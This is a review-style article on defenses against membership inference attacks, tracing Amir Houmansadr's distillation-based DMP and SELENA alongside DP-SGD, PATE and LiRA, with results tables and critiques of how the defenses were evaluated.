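# Amir Houmansadr's distillation- and diffusion-based defenses for membership privacy

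## Membership inference, DP-SGD and the first empirical defenses

A membership inference attack guesses whether a given record was in a machine learning model's training data (a member) or not (a non-member). Amir Houmansadr, a computer science professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who works on network and AI security, has helped build several defenses against these attacks. They include Distillation for Membership Privacy (DMP, 2021), which trains the released model on another model's predictions instead of on the private data; the related SELENA (2022); and Diffence (2025), which regenerates a model's inputs with a diffusion model. All of these are empirical defenses, meaning they are judged by how well they resist known attacks. The main alternative, a modified form of training called DP-SGD, has a mathematically proven privacy guarantee but tends to reduce accuracy.

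A membership inference attacker already has a person's record and learns whether it was in the model's training data. The harm depends on what membership reveals about the person. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave the standard medical example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, perhaps to choose drug doses, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data can infer that the person has the disease.

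Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With black-box access, an attacker can send records to the model and read its predictions, usually a probability for each class. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's parameters and can compute quantities such as the gradient for a record, which shows the direction in which further training on that record would push each parameter. A company that sells predictions through a web service grants black-box access, while one that ships its model inside a phone app grants white-box access to anyone who extracts the model from the app.

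### Why models leak, and the simplest attack

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, on the training records. A large neural network can do this partly by memorizing those records. As a result, according to Song and Mittal's *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020), the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1 on members and usually a lower one on new data. This difference leaks information about which records were used in training.

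Shokri and colleagues inferred membership using "shadow models", which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can train a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on members from their outputs on non-members. They then apply this classifier to the target's outputs. Against a model that Google's prediction service had trained on 10,000 shopping records, 94% of the records flagged as members were members, taking the median over classes. The figure was 74% for Amazon's service in its default configuration.

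A much cruder attack needs no shadow models at all. The attacker guesses "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly, and "non-member" otherwise. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) named this the gap attack. If half of the records are members, the attacker is right on the members that the model gets right and on the non-members that it gets wrong:

attack accuracy = ½ × (training accuracy) + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = 50% + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy)

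The difference between training and test accuracy is the generalization gap, so the attack scores 50% plus half the gap.

The formula predicts attack accuracy well on real models. The DMP paper, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, includes an undefended model trained on 10,000 Texas hospital records to pick one of 100 classes of treatment. The model was right on every training record and on 48.7% of new ones. For that gap of 51.3 points, the formula gives an attack accuracy of about 75.7%. An attack that guesses "member" when the loss falls below a threshold reached 76.1%. On all six undefended models in the paper, the formula comes within about one point of this attack's measured accuracy.

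In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved a slightly different form of the same relation, in which the share of members the attacker flags minus the share of non-members wrongly flagged equals the gap. So a classifier that overfits necessarily leaks, but the reverse doesn't hold. They also constructed a rigged training algorithm that barely overfits and still reveals membership almost perfectly to someone who holds a secret key.

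That construction is artificial, but the DMP paper's results support the same conclusion. Two of its undefended image classifiers have nearly the same gap, 33.8 and 34.4 points, but one has 0.77 million parameters and the other has 25.6 million. A white-box attack reached 72.2% on the smaller model and 82.3% on the larger one. Closing the gap is therefore necessary for a defense, but not sufficient.

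### Measuring an attack

Early papers mostly report attack accuracy, the share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members. Another common measure is attack AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing gives 50% on both measures.

Attack accuracy and AUC are both averages over everyone, so they can hide a defense's failure to protect a few people. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, an attacker who identifies 100 of the members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has an attack accuracy of 50.25% and an AUC of 50.5%. A paper reporting those figures would conclude that the defense works, even though it has failed completely for those 100 people.

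A better measure for this purpose is the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, for example 0.1%. In the case above, the TPR would be about 1.1%, eleven times the rate from guessing. Carlini et al. proposed this measure when they introduced LiRA, a stronger attack that came after DMP, and much of the field adopted it.

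An attack's true-positive rate (TPR) across all members can still miss individuals whose membership is exposed. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, imagine a "name and shame" defense that announces whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With 10,000 members, that person's exposure raises the TPR from 0.1% to only about 0.11%. Adding more well-protected members lowers the TPR further, even though the named person remains exposed.

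### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other end, by limiting how much any one record can change the outcome of training. The definition in Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, runs as follows. Let M be a randomized training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in a single record, and S any set of possible outcomes. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such choice,

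Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. The δ (delta) allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability, preferably below one over the number of records.

Getting from here to membership inference takes one step. Pick a record, and let D contain it and D′ lack it. Let S be the set of trained models on which the attacker would guess "member" for that record. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, the one on the right is the false positive rate, and the definition becomes

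TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

At an FPR of 0.1%, ε = 1 caps the TPR at about 0.27%, which is very good protection. At ε = 8, the multiplier is about 2,981 and the cap is 298%, so the bound gives no protection at this FPR. The cap passes 100% at about ε = 6.9.

Aerni and colleagues point out that these rates are for one fixed record, over the randomness in training and in the attack. The guarantee therefore covers the most exposed person in the dataset, unlike a population average. But real attacks may succeed far less often than the bound allows, so a well-tuned DP-SGD can still be a competitive empirical defense even when its ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

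DP-SGD gets its guarantee by changing ordinary stochastic gradient descent, in which a model repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and moves its parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on them. One step of Abadi and colleagues' version goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch, of L examples on average, and compute the gradient for each example separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. A gradient shorter than C stays as it is; one five times too long shrinks to a fifth of its size.
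3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by L to get a noisy average, and move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

Clipping prevents any record, however odd, from shifting the gradient sum by more than C. The noise is proportional to C, so it blurs whatever shift remains. Each step still loses some privacy, and an accounting procedure adds up the total. A tighter procedure can prove a smaller ε for the same training run and model. For one setting (1% of the data per batch, σ = 4, 10,000 steps, δ = 0.00001), Abadi and colleagues' method gives an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gives 9.34.

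DP-SGD lowers accuracy because clipping distorts the average gradient and the added noise makes it less precise. A stronger privacy guarantee needs more noise. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr judged the resulting accuracy "prohibitively low" on hard tasks such as classifying the Texas records.

### The defenses that DMP set out to beat

Houmansadr's first attempt at something cheaper was adversarial regularization. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, argued that differential privacy pays for more than the job requires, since it protects every possible training dataset, while a model's owner needs to protect only the one at hand. Their method trains the classifier f together with an attacker, a second neural network h that tries to tell members from non-members:

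minimize over f: [ loss of f + λ × (the best gain any h can achieve against f) ]

The attacker and the classifier train in turns. The attacker trains for a few steps on the classifier's predictions for the training data and for a separate set of records from the same population. The classifier then takes a step to reduce both its own loss and the attacker's success, with λ setting the weight given to privacy relative to accuracy. If both networks reach the ideal solution, the classifier's outputs on members and non-members have the same distribution, and no black-box attack can do better than random guessing.

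Nasr and colleagues reported a modest loss of test accuracy. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, test accuracy fell from 80.1% to 76.5%, while attack accuracy fell from 67.6% to 51.6%. On the Texas records, test accuracy fell from 51.9% to 47.5% and attack accuracy from 63% to 51.0%.

But the gap formula, applied to the training and test accuracies that they published for their defended models, gives a rather different picture:

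| Defended model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Reported attack accuracy | Gap attack, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 51.6% | 57.9% |
| Texas100 | 55.0% | 47.5% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 images, AlexNet | 66.3% | 43.6% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-100 images, DenseNet | 80.3% | 67.6% | 51.0% | 56.4% |

In every row, the most naive attack possible does better than the trained attacker. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure, since Nasr and colleagues averaged the probability their attacker gave to the right answer instead of counting right answers. The rest must come from the attacker, because the guarantee assumes the best possible h and the trained neural network falls short of it.

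Song and Mittal confirmed the problem by experiment. They retrained the defended models and attacked them with simple thresholds on the predicted probabilities, using a separate threshold for each class. Attack accuracy was 59.5% on Purchase100 and 58.6% on the Texas records. They also tried stopping ordinary training early, at about the same test accuracy as the defended model. On Purchase100, this worked about as well as adversarial regularization, with 76.4% test accuracy and 59.2% attack accuracy, compared with 76.6% and 59.5% for the defended model.

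*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) changes a model's outputs without retraining the model. The defender trains an attack classifier, then looks for a small change to each list of probabilities that leaves this classifier at 50/50 on whether the input was in the training data. The defender hopes the same change will also work against other attackers' classifiers. The most probable class must stay the same, so the model loses no accuracy.

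That constraint leaves MemGuard open to the gap attack, which uses only the predicted class. On a defended Texas model, Jia and colleagues' attacks reached 50.3% accuracy, while Song and Mittal's reached 74.2%. The gap attack scored 74.2% on this model both with and without MemGuard. The defense did reduce the strongest attack's accuracy from 79.4% to 74.2%. It offers no protection against an attacker with white-box access, who can run the model without the added noise.

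Unlike the other defenses in this group, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) carries a differential privacy guarantee. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) split the private data into disjoint parts and train a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on the class of each record in a public, unlabeled set. PATE adds random noise to the vote counts and outputs only the winning class. A "student" model trains on the public records with these labels, and only the student model is released.

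Each private record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change only one vote, and the noise hides a change of one vote. For handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues used noise with a scale of 20 votes, so each answered query adds at most 0.1 to ε. Training the student uses a limited number of queries. After that, the privacy loss is fixed, however many people query the student or inspect its parameters. The digit classifier reached 98.00% accuracy at ε = 2.04. A classifier for photographs of house numbers reached 90.66% at ε = 8.19, which is too large for the bound to be informative at an FPR of 0.1%.

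Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attributed PATE's weakness to splitting the private data among many teachers. Each teacher is less accurate because it sees only a small fraction of the data, and combining their votes doesn't make up for the loss. When the researchers ran PATE on small color photographs with ε below 10, the noisy vote produced hardly any labels for the student to learn from. DMP also trains a student, but it uses a single teacher trained on all the private data and adds no noise to that teacher's predictions.

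## Distillation for Membership Privacy, 2019 to 2021

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to compress a large model into a smaller one that can run on a phone. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019), in *Reconciling Utility and Membership Privacy via Knowledge Distillation*, used it for privacy instead, and gave the student the same architecture as the teacher. DMP has three phases:

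1. Train the teacher on the private data in the ordinary way, with no protection.
2. Choose reference data, which are unlabeled records from the same population as the private data but separate from it. Run each one through the teacher and save its soft label, the full list of class probabilities.
3. Train the student from scratch on the reference records and their soft labels. Release the student and keep the teacher secret.

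In the third phase, the student minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's soft labels. Write t(x) and s(x) for the teacher's and student's soft labels on a record x, and X for the reference set. The student's loss is

(1/|X|) × Σ over x in X of Σ over classes i of t(x)ᵢ × log( t(x)ᵢ / s(x)ᵢ )

This is zero when the two lists of probabilities agree on every reference record, and it grows as they diverge. If the student matches the teacher closely on records that the teacher never trained on, it should be about as accurate as the teacher on new data.

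The reference data doesn't have to be public. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr have in mind an organization such as a bank, which has many unlabeled records but few labeled ones because labeling is expensive.

The privacy benefit should come from training the student without the private data. Training pushes the teacher toward confident predictions on members, the records in its training set. The student isn't pushed the same way because its loss includes no members. It can learn about them only through the teacher's predictions on other records.

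Some information about the private records reaches the student. On Purchase100, the student classified 84.2% of the private records correctly but only 74.1% of new ones, although it had trained on neither. It scored 80.8% on the reference records it had trained on, partly because it had learned the teacher's mistakes on them. In all five models for which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report these figures, the student's accuracy was highest on private records and lowest on new ones.

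### Proposition 1: which reference records leak less

The DMP paper recommends, in Proposition 1, reference records that lie far from the private data and on which the teacher's predictions have low entropy. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The idea is that the teacher gives an easy-to-classify record the same confident prediction whether or not any particular member was in the training data, so the prediction reveals little about that member.

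The proof borrows an assumption from Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*. They treat training as random, with low-loss parameters more likely to come out:

Pr(θ | D) ∝ exp( −(1/c) × total loss of θ on D )

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and c is a constant for how random the training is. Now let D′ be the private dataset D with one record z removed, and let t and t′ be the teachers trained on D and D′. Someone who sees the student s learns little about z if s was about equally likely to come out in both cases, which means that this quantity is small:

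R = | log [ Pr(s | D, X) / Pr(s | D′, X) ] |

The argument gets from R to entropy in five steps:

1. Apply the assumption to the student, whose loss is the KL divergence. R is then at most 1/c times the sum, over the reference records, of the absolute difference between the student's KL divergence from t and from t′. This leaves out the normalizing terms that make the probabilities add up to one, which Sablayrolles and colleagues keep.
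2. Replace the KL divergence with the teacher's ordinary loss on the correct label. The support for this is experimental: on Purchase100, the two differences were strongly correlated.
3. Estimate how much removing z would change the teacher's loss on a reference record x, without retraining. This uses an influence function, which, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) describes it, approximates how the trained parameters move when one training record gets more weight. With n private records, the change in loss is roughly (1/n) × |∇L(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)|, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of its average second derivatives. It is a straight-line estimate, and a deep network's loss is not a straight line.
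4. For a given z, only ∇L(x) depends on the reference record. So choose records with small gradients, which tend to be those with low loss.
5. Nobody can compute the loss on an unlabeled record, so use the entropy of the teacher's prediction instead.

The last step is the weakest, because a model can be confidently wrong. If the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.11 (using natural logarithms) whichever class is correct. But the loss is 0.02 if the first class is correct and 4.6 if the second one is. A single member could even cause the mistake. If a mislabeled patient record closely resembles a reference record, the teacher may confidently predict the wrong label for the reference record, and its prediction might be different if that patient had been left out of the training data. The entropy rule would select this reference record as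 safe because the prediction has low entropy.

Another gap is that the proposition calls for records far from the private data, but its derivation doesn't use distance. Picking low-entropy records doesn't ensure that they are far away, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found no correlation between how close two records are and the entropy of the teacher's predictions on them. The proof also keeps the reference set fixed when z is removed, but DMP chooses that set using a teacher whose training data included z.

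Proposition 1 is a rule of thumb for ranking reference records and does not bound R. Unlike a differential privacy guarantee, R concerns only one particular private dataset.

The rule of choosing low-entropy records worked in an experiment on Purchase100. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained a teacher on 10,000 records, sorted the remaining records by the entropy of its predictions, and trained a separate student on each successive block of 10,000. Attack accuracy rose with entropy, from about 54% to 59%. Test accuracy rose too, because less certain predictions carry more information about how the classes relate. Choosing low-entropy records therefore somewhat reduces test accuracy.

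Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found a similar trade-off in the size of the reference set. Adding records made the student more accurate but also more vulnerable, and both effects slowed once the student matched the teacher's test accuracy.

### Temperature

Practitioners can also tune DMP by changing the teacher's temperature, a number that divides the teacher's raw scores before they become probabilities. For raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 across three classes, the soft label is about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) at temperature 1 and about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) at temperature 4. The entropy rises from 0.44 to 1.02 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

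Shejwalkar and Houmansadr advise raising the temperature to reduce leakage. This does not contradict Proposition 1, which favors low entropy, because the proposition compares different records at one temperature. Raising the temperature changes the soft labels of all the records at once, and it can shrink the difference between a teacher's predictions with and without z. Suppose that removing z lowers the top score in the example from 4 to 3.5. At temperature 1, the top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.80, while at temperature 4 it falls only from 0.51 to 0.48.

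This doesn't hold for every record, though. If the scores are 10, 2 and 0, the same half-point drop lowers the top probability by less than 0.001 at temperature 1, but from 0.82 to 0.80 at temperature 4, so the higher temperature makes the difference easier to detect. Proposition 1 selects very confident predictions like this one, so the two pieces of advice can conflict.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that a higher temperature reduced both the attack's success and the student's accuracy for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, trained on the CIFAR-100 images. For a small DenseNet, a more modern network, trained on the same images, raising the temperature from 2 to 4 narrowed the student's generalization gap from 4.7 to 3.6 points and raised its test accuracy from 61.6% to 63.1%. Raising the temperature to 6 narrowed the gap further, to 0.8 points, but lowered accuracy to 54.9%.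 In the main experiments, they used temperature 4 for these two networks and temperature 1 for a larger DenseNet and for the CIFAR-10 images.

### Results against adversarial regularization

The main experiments used the Purchase100 shopping records, the Texas hospital records, and two sets of small color photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. For the shopping and hospital records, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr trained the teacher on 10,000 records and used the entropy rule to pick 10,000 reference records from the rest. For the photographs, they trained the teacher on 25,000 images and used all of the other 25,000 as reference data, so none of the image results involved the entropy rule.

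They assumed a strong attacker, who has white-box access and already knows half of the members, along with several thousand non-members. The attacker uses these known records to train a neural network that guesses membership from features such as the target model's predictions, loss and gradients. To compare the defenses at similar levels of privacy, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tuned adversarial regularization so that its attack accuracy came close to DMP's. Each cell below gives test accuracy, then white-box attack accuracy:

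| Task and model | No defense | Adversarial regularization | DMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 76.0% / 77.1% | 56.5% / 55.8% | 74.1% / 55.3% |
| Texas100 | 48.7% / 84.0% | 33.5% / 58.2% | 48.6% / 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 36.8% / 90.3% | 19.7% / 54.3% | 35.7% / 55.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-12 | 65.2% / 72.2% | 26.5% / 51.4% | 63.1% / 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-19 | 65.5% / 82.3% | 33.9% / 54.2% | 65.3% / 54.7% |
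| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.5% / 77.9% | 53.4% / 51.9% | 65.0% / 51.3% |

DMP brought attack accuracy below 56% on every task and lowered test accuracy by at most 2.5 points. On the larger DenseNet, the student model was 65.3% accurate, compared with 33.9% for adversarial regularization at about the same attack accuracy.

Adversarial regularization preserves more test accuracy at weaker settings, but it then protects much less. At what Shejwalkar and Houmansadr considered its best trade-off, the larger DenseNet reached 53.7% test accuracy with an attack accuracy of 69.5%. Their version may also have been weak. On Purchase100, its best trade-off was 68.1% test accuracy and 62.3% attack accuracy, while the adversarially regularized model that Song and Mittal attacked had a higher test accuracy of 76.6% and a lower attack accuracy of 59.5%. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable,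 but DMP's advantage on that task could be much smaller than it appears in the table.

Ordinary regularization methods did no better. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, matched DMP's low attack accuracy on Purchase100 only when its test accuracy fell to 42.5%. These comparisons all use attack accuracy, so they can't rule out that a few members remain fully exposed.

### Results against DP-SGD and PATE

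Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared DMP with DP-SGD only on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the easiest of their image tasks:

| Defense | ε | Generalization gap (points) | Test accuracy | White-box attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.5 | 67.5% | 77.9% |
| DMP | – | 3.1 | 65.0% | 51.3% |
| DP-SGD | 198.5 | 3.6 | 52.2% | 51.7% |
| DP-SGD | 50.2 | 1.3 | 36.9% | 50.2% |
| DP-SGD | 12.5 | 0.3 | 31.7% | 50.0% |
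| DP-SGD | 6.8 | −1.6 | 29.4% | 49.9% |

At nearly equal attack accuracy, DMP was 12.8 points more accurate than DP-SGD. But an ε of 198.5 guarantees almost nothing, because the bound multiplies the false positive rate by e^198.5, or about 10^86. Even at ε = 12.5, the multiplier is about 268,000. For an attacker who starts at even odds, Sablayrolles and colleagues' bound caps the probability of membership at 0.5 + ε/4, which has no effect once ε reaches 2 because the cap is then at least 1.

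The 12.8-point gap is therefore between two empirical defenses, and its size depends on how well DP-SGD was tuned. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr state that raising ε further doesn't improve DP-SGD's trade-off, but they give no figures for larger values.

DMP also had more data. Its student trained on 25,000 unlabeled images, and nothing in the paper indicates that DP-SGD received them. DP-SGD could have used these images without weakening its guarantee, provided that the images themselves don't need protection. A model trained with DP-SGD could label them for a student to learn from, since differential privacy extends to anything computed from the private model's outputs. The workshop version of the DMP paper, *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy via Knowledge Transfer*, suggests that other defenses could adopt knowledge transfer to improve their trade-offs.

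Another of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments gives some idea of how much the extra images matter. For cases where no reference data exist, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images resembling its training data, on the 25,000 private images. They then used its output as the reference set:

| Reference data | Test accuracy | White-box attack accuracy |
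|---|---|---|
| 25,000 real images | 65.0% | 51.3% |
| 12,500 GAN images | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| 25,000 GAN images | 56.8% | 51.3% |
| 37,500 GAN images | 57.5% | 52.1% |

When DMP uses 25,000 GAN images, it has no data that DP-SGD lacked, and its lead over DP-SGD at ε = 198.5 shrinks from 12.8 points to 4.6. The GAN also adds a way for private data to leak, because it trains on the private images without protection and could reproduce parts of them. The attack used here found little sign of this leakage, but Proposition 1 doesn't cover it.

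PATE did receive the same 25,000 unlabeled images. For this test, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr switched to a network suited to the semi-supervised training that PATE's student needs. The network reached 79.6% test accuracy without any defense and 76.8% with DMP, which had an attack accuracy of 50.8%. PATE's best student reached 68.1%, at an ε of 11,684. At ε = 42.9, PATE labeled only 23 images and its student was 38.3% accurate.

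PATE split the 25,000 private images evenly among its teachers, so with 25 teachers, each was trained on only 1,000. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that, before any noise was added, the combined vote was right on 54.5% of the reference images with 25 teachers and 64.9% with five. Attacks on PATE were no more than about 50% accurate in any published run, so it protected members at least as well as DMP, but its models were far less accurate.

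### The reference data and an adaptive attack

In some applications, the reference data are as sensitive as the private data. The Texas reference records, for example, also belong to hospital patients. Since the released student trains directly on these records, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tested whether the attacks could identify which records were in the reference set. White-box attack accuracy was between 50.9% and 53.9% on the five models they tested, and they concluded that DMP poses no membership inference risk to its reference data. Their explanation is that the student learns the teacher's noisy soft labels for these records and never sees the correct ones.

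These numbers do not support a conclusion of "no risk." On CIFAR-10, the attack scored 53.9% on the reference data and 51.3% on the private data, so the reference images were more exposed. The attacks were also designed for models trained on correct labels, and these students were not trained that way.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DMP against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense. They reasoned that the teacher's predictions have low entropy both on members, which it has memorized, and on the reference records that the entropy rule selects. An attacker might therefore guess that a record is a member if it is close to a reference record. This attack did about as well as random guessing.

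That result provides little evidence about how much the student leaks, because the attack doesn't use the student's predictions. It tests only whether the choice of reference records reveals membership. An attacker who knows how DMP works could instead train teachers with and without a given record, distill a student from each, and compare the released model with the two groups of students. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr left further adaptive attacks to future work.

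## SELENA, attacks on distillation and a stronger DP-SGD baseline, 2021 to 2026

DMP needs reference data, which many organizations don't have and which may itself be sensitive. In *A Cautionary Tale*, Kaplan, Xu and colleagues (2023) criticized earlier researchers for saying little about the privacy of the reference data in such defenses. This omission can make comparisons misleading, because a defense may protect the private records better only by leaking more about the reference records.

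Kaplan and colleagues also proposed a very simple baseline, which trains one model on both datasets by minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses. The weights determine which dataset gets more protection. This baseline beat the leading defenses that use reference data at almost every balance of privacy between the two datasets, even when the reference data were public. The result doesn't settle whether DMP is worth using, because Kaplan and colleagues concentrated on regularization methods such as adversarial regularization, and their baseline needs labels for the reference records, which DMP's intended users don't have.

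Another option is to distill without reference data. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) describes complementary knowledge distillation and a "pseudo" version of it, both of which train the student only on private records. But a teacher makes overconfident predictions on its own training records, and the student could learn to copy them. SELENA avoids this by labeling each record only with teachers that trained without it. Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, including Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, introduced the defense in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021).

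### How SELENA works

SELENA trains 25 teachers and one student:

1. For each private record, choose 10 of the 25 teachers at random to leave it out. Train each teacher on the records that remain for it, about 60% of the data.
2. Compute a soft label for each private record by averaging the predictions of the 10 teachers that trained without it.
3. Train the student on all the private records with these soft labels. Release only the student.

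The teachers' training sets overlap, so each teacher sees far more data than it would in PATE, where 25 teachers would get 4% each.

Tang and colleagues call the set of teachers Split-AI and first analyze it as if it answered queries directly. For a member, it averages the outputs of the 10 teachers that left the record out. For any other record, it picks a random member and uses that member's 10 teachers. Either way, the answer comes from teachers that never trained on the queried record. Tang and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees only one such answer guesses membership correctly exactly 50% of the time.

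Releasing Split-AI would be unsafe, however. An attacker could slightly change a member's record so that Split-AI no longer matches it to the training set and may use teachers that trained on the original. The attacker could also send the same record repeatedly, because Split-AI's answers vary only for non-members. Distillation blocks both attacks because it queries Split-AI exactly once for each private record and the attacker can query only the student.

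The guarantee for the student is weaker:

attack accuracy ≤ 50% + α + β

Here α limits how much the distribution of the student's predictions on a record may differ from the distribution of Split-AI's, and β is the share of records that may exceed this limit. Tang and colleagues assume that both are small. Even then, the bound is an average over records, so if β is 1%, one record in 100 could be completely exposed and the bound would rise by only one percentage point. The bound also covers only an attacker who makes a single query, on the record itself.

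### SELENA's results

Tang and colleagues tested SELENA against black-box attackers who already knew half of the members. Each cell gives test accuracy, then the accuracy of the best attack:

| Defense | Purchase100 | Texas100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% / 67.3% | 52.3% / 66.0% | 77.0% / 74.8% |
| MemGuard | 83.2% / 65.8% | 52.3% / 64.7% | 77.0% / 69.9% |
| Adversarial regularization | 78.5% / 57.4% | 45.6% / 60.5% | 71.5% / 59.0% |
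| SELENA | 79.3% / 54.3% | 52.6% / 55.1% | 74.6% / 58.3% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 56.0% / 52.8% | 39.1% / 53.8% | – |

On Purchase100 and CIFAR-100, the best attack on SELENA was adaptive. The attacker trained a separate Split-AI on the known members, used it to estimate the soft labels of other records, and compared these estimates with the released model's predictions. On CIFAR-100, attack accuracy against SELENA came within a point of attack accuracy against adversarial regularization, although SELENA's test accuracy was 3.1 points higher.

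SELENA also did better than early stopping, which had matched adversarial regularization in Song and Mittal's Purchase100 test. At about the same attack accuracy, SELENA's test accuracy was higher by 8.0 points on Purchase100, 11.0 on CIFAR-100 and 13.4 on the Texas records. But training SELENA on CIFAR-100 took 29.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.8 hours for the undefended model.

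DP-SGD lost much more accuracy, but it also met a much stricter privacy requirement. At ε = 4, its guarantee caps the TPR at about 5.5% when the FPR is 0.1%, for every record and every attack. SELENA has no comparable guarantee. A fairer test of SELENA as an empirical defense would loosen DP-SGD's guarantee until the two had similar test accuracy, then compare how much they leak.

Tang and colleagues also identified a weakness in SELENA when two nearly identical records have different labels. A teacher's prediction on one record then depends on whether it trained on the other, so leaving one of them out of the teacher's training set doesn't remove its influence. They argued that such pairs are rare in real data. On CIFAR-100, only six of 50,000 members had a differently labeled test image within the smallest distance they examined.

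### LiRA, and what a student reveals about its teacher's data

Most of the attacks described so far apply one rule to all records, or to all records of a class, but some records are harder to classify than others. Suppose a model gives the correct class of an odd-looking image a probability of 60%. If most members get more than 90%, a single threshold would mark this image as a non-member. But if models trained without the image usually give about 5%, and models trained with it about 60%, the image is very probably a member.

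LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack by Carlini et al., makes this comparison for each record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. The attacker then computes a score for the record from each model, such as the raw score of the correct class, and fits one normal distribution to each half. If the target model's score is s, the evidence for membership is

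N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the normal density and μ and σ² are the mean and variance for models trained with the record ("in") or without it ("out"). A large ratio means that the record is probably a member.

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) adapted LiRA to distillation. They trained shadow teachers, distilled each into a shadow student, and fitted LiRA's two distributions to the students' scores. The DMP paper's adaptive attack did not use this method. They ran their own attack on CIFAR-10, Purchase100, the Texas records and a small language model trained on the WikiText103 text dataset.

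Distillation reduced the attack's success on average, but protection was very uneven. For 5% of the teacher's records, attack accuracy fell by less than 8 points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on Purchase100 and less than 4 on the Texas records. Some of these records were hard to attack even before distillation, so a small drop doesn't always mean the defense failed. Others were easy to attack on the teacher and remained so on the student. The language model's training data showed the same pattern.

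A student can reveal a record that it never trained on. Jagielski and colleagues traced this leak to the soft labels with a second attack, which uses only the teacher's predictions on the student's training records. One target was a photograph of a red parrot, labeled "bird". The attack used the predictions on ten other images and was right 73% of the time about whether the parrot was in the teacher's training data. Only two of the ten images were birds. The others had similar red hues, and a teacher that had trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds.

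Most of the information about the parrot is in the probability that these few images are birds. The attack was much weaker when it used each image's own class instead, and using all the student's images added noise. Without either refinement, it did no better than chance. It also needs thousands of shadow models to work well, so Jagielski and colleagues present it more as an explanation of the leak than as a practical threat.

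The attack on the whole distillation process is more practical but still assumes a strong attacker, who has the target records before training the shadow models, knows the student's training records, and can repeat the distillation about 100 times. Jagielski and colleagues chose these assumptions to measure the worst case.

### Testing DMP's advice on entropy and temperature

DMP recommends reference records with low-entropy predictions. To test this, Jagielski and colleagues trained a teacher on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 images, which belong to different classes, to train the student. Leakage was lowest with the lowest-entropy images, higher with random ones and highest with the highest-entropy ones, as DMP's Proposition 1 predicts.

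The results gave less support to the proposition's other recommendation, to choose records far from the private data, because distance doesn't help if it makes the teacher's predictions less certain. Near-duplicates of private records leaked more, so removing them helps. But the CIFAR-100 images, which came from different classes, also leaked more than ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The teacher was less certain about them, with a mean entropy of 0.39 for the lowest-entropy group, compared with 0.24 for the CIFAR-10 images.

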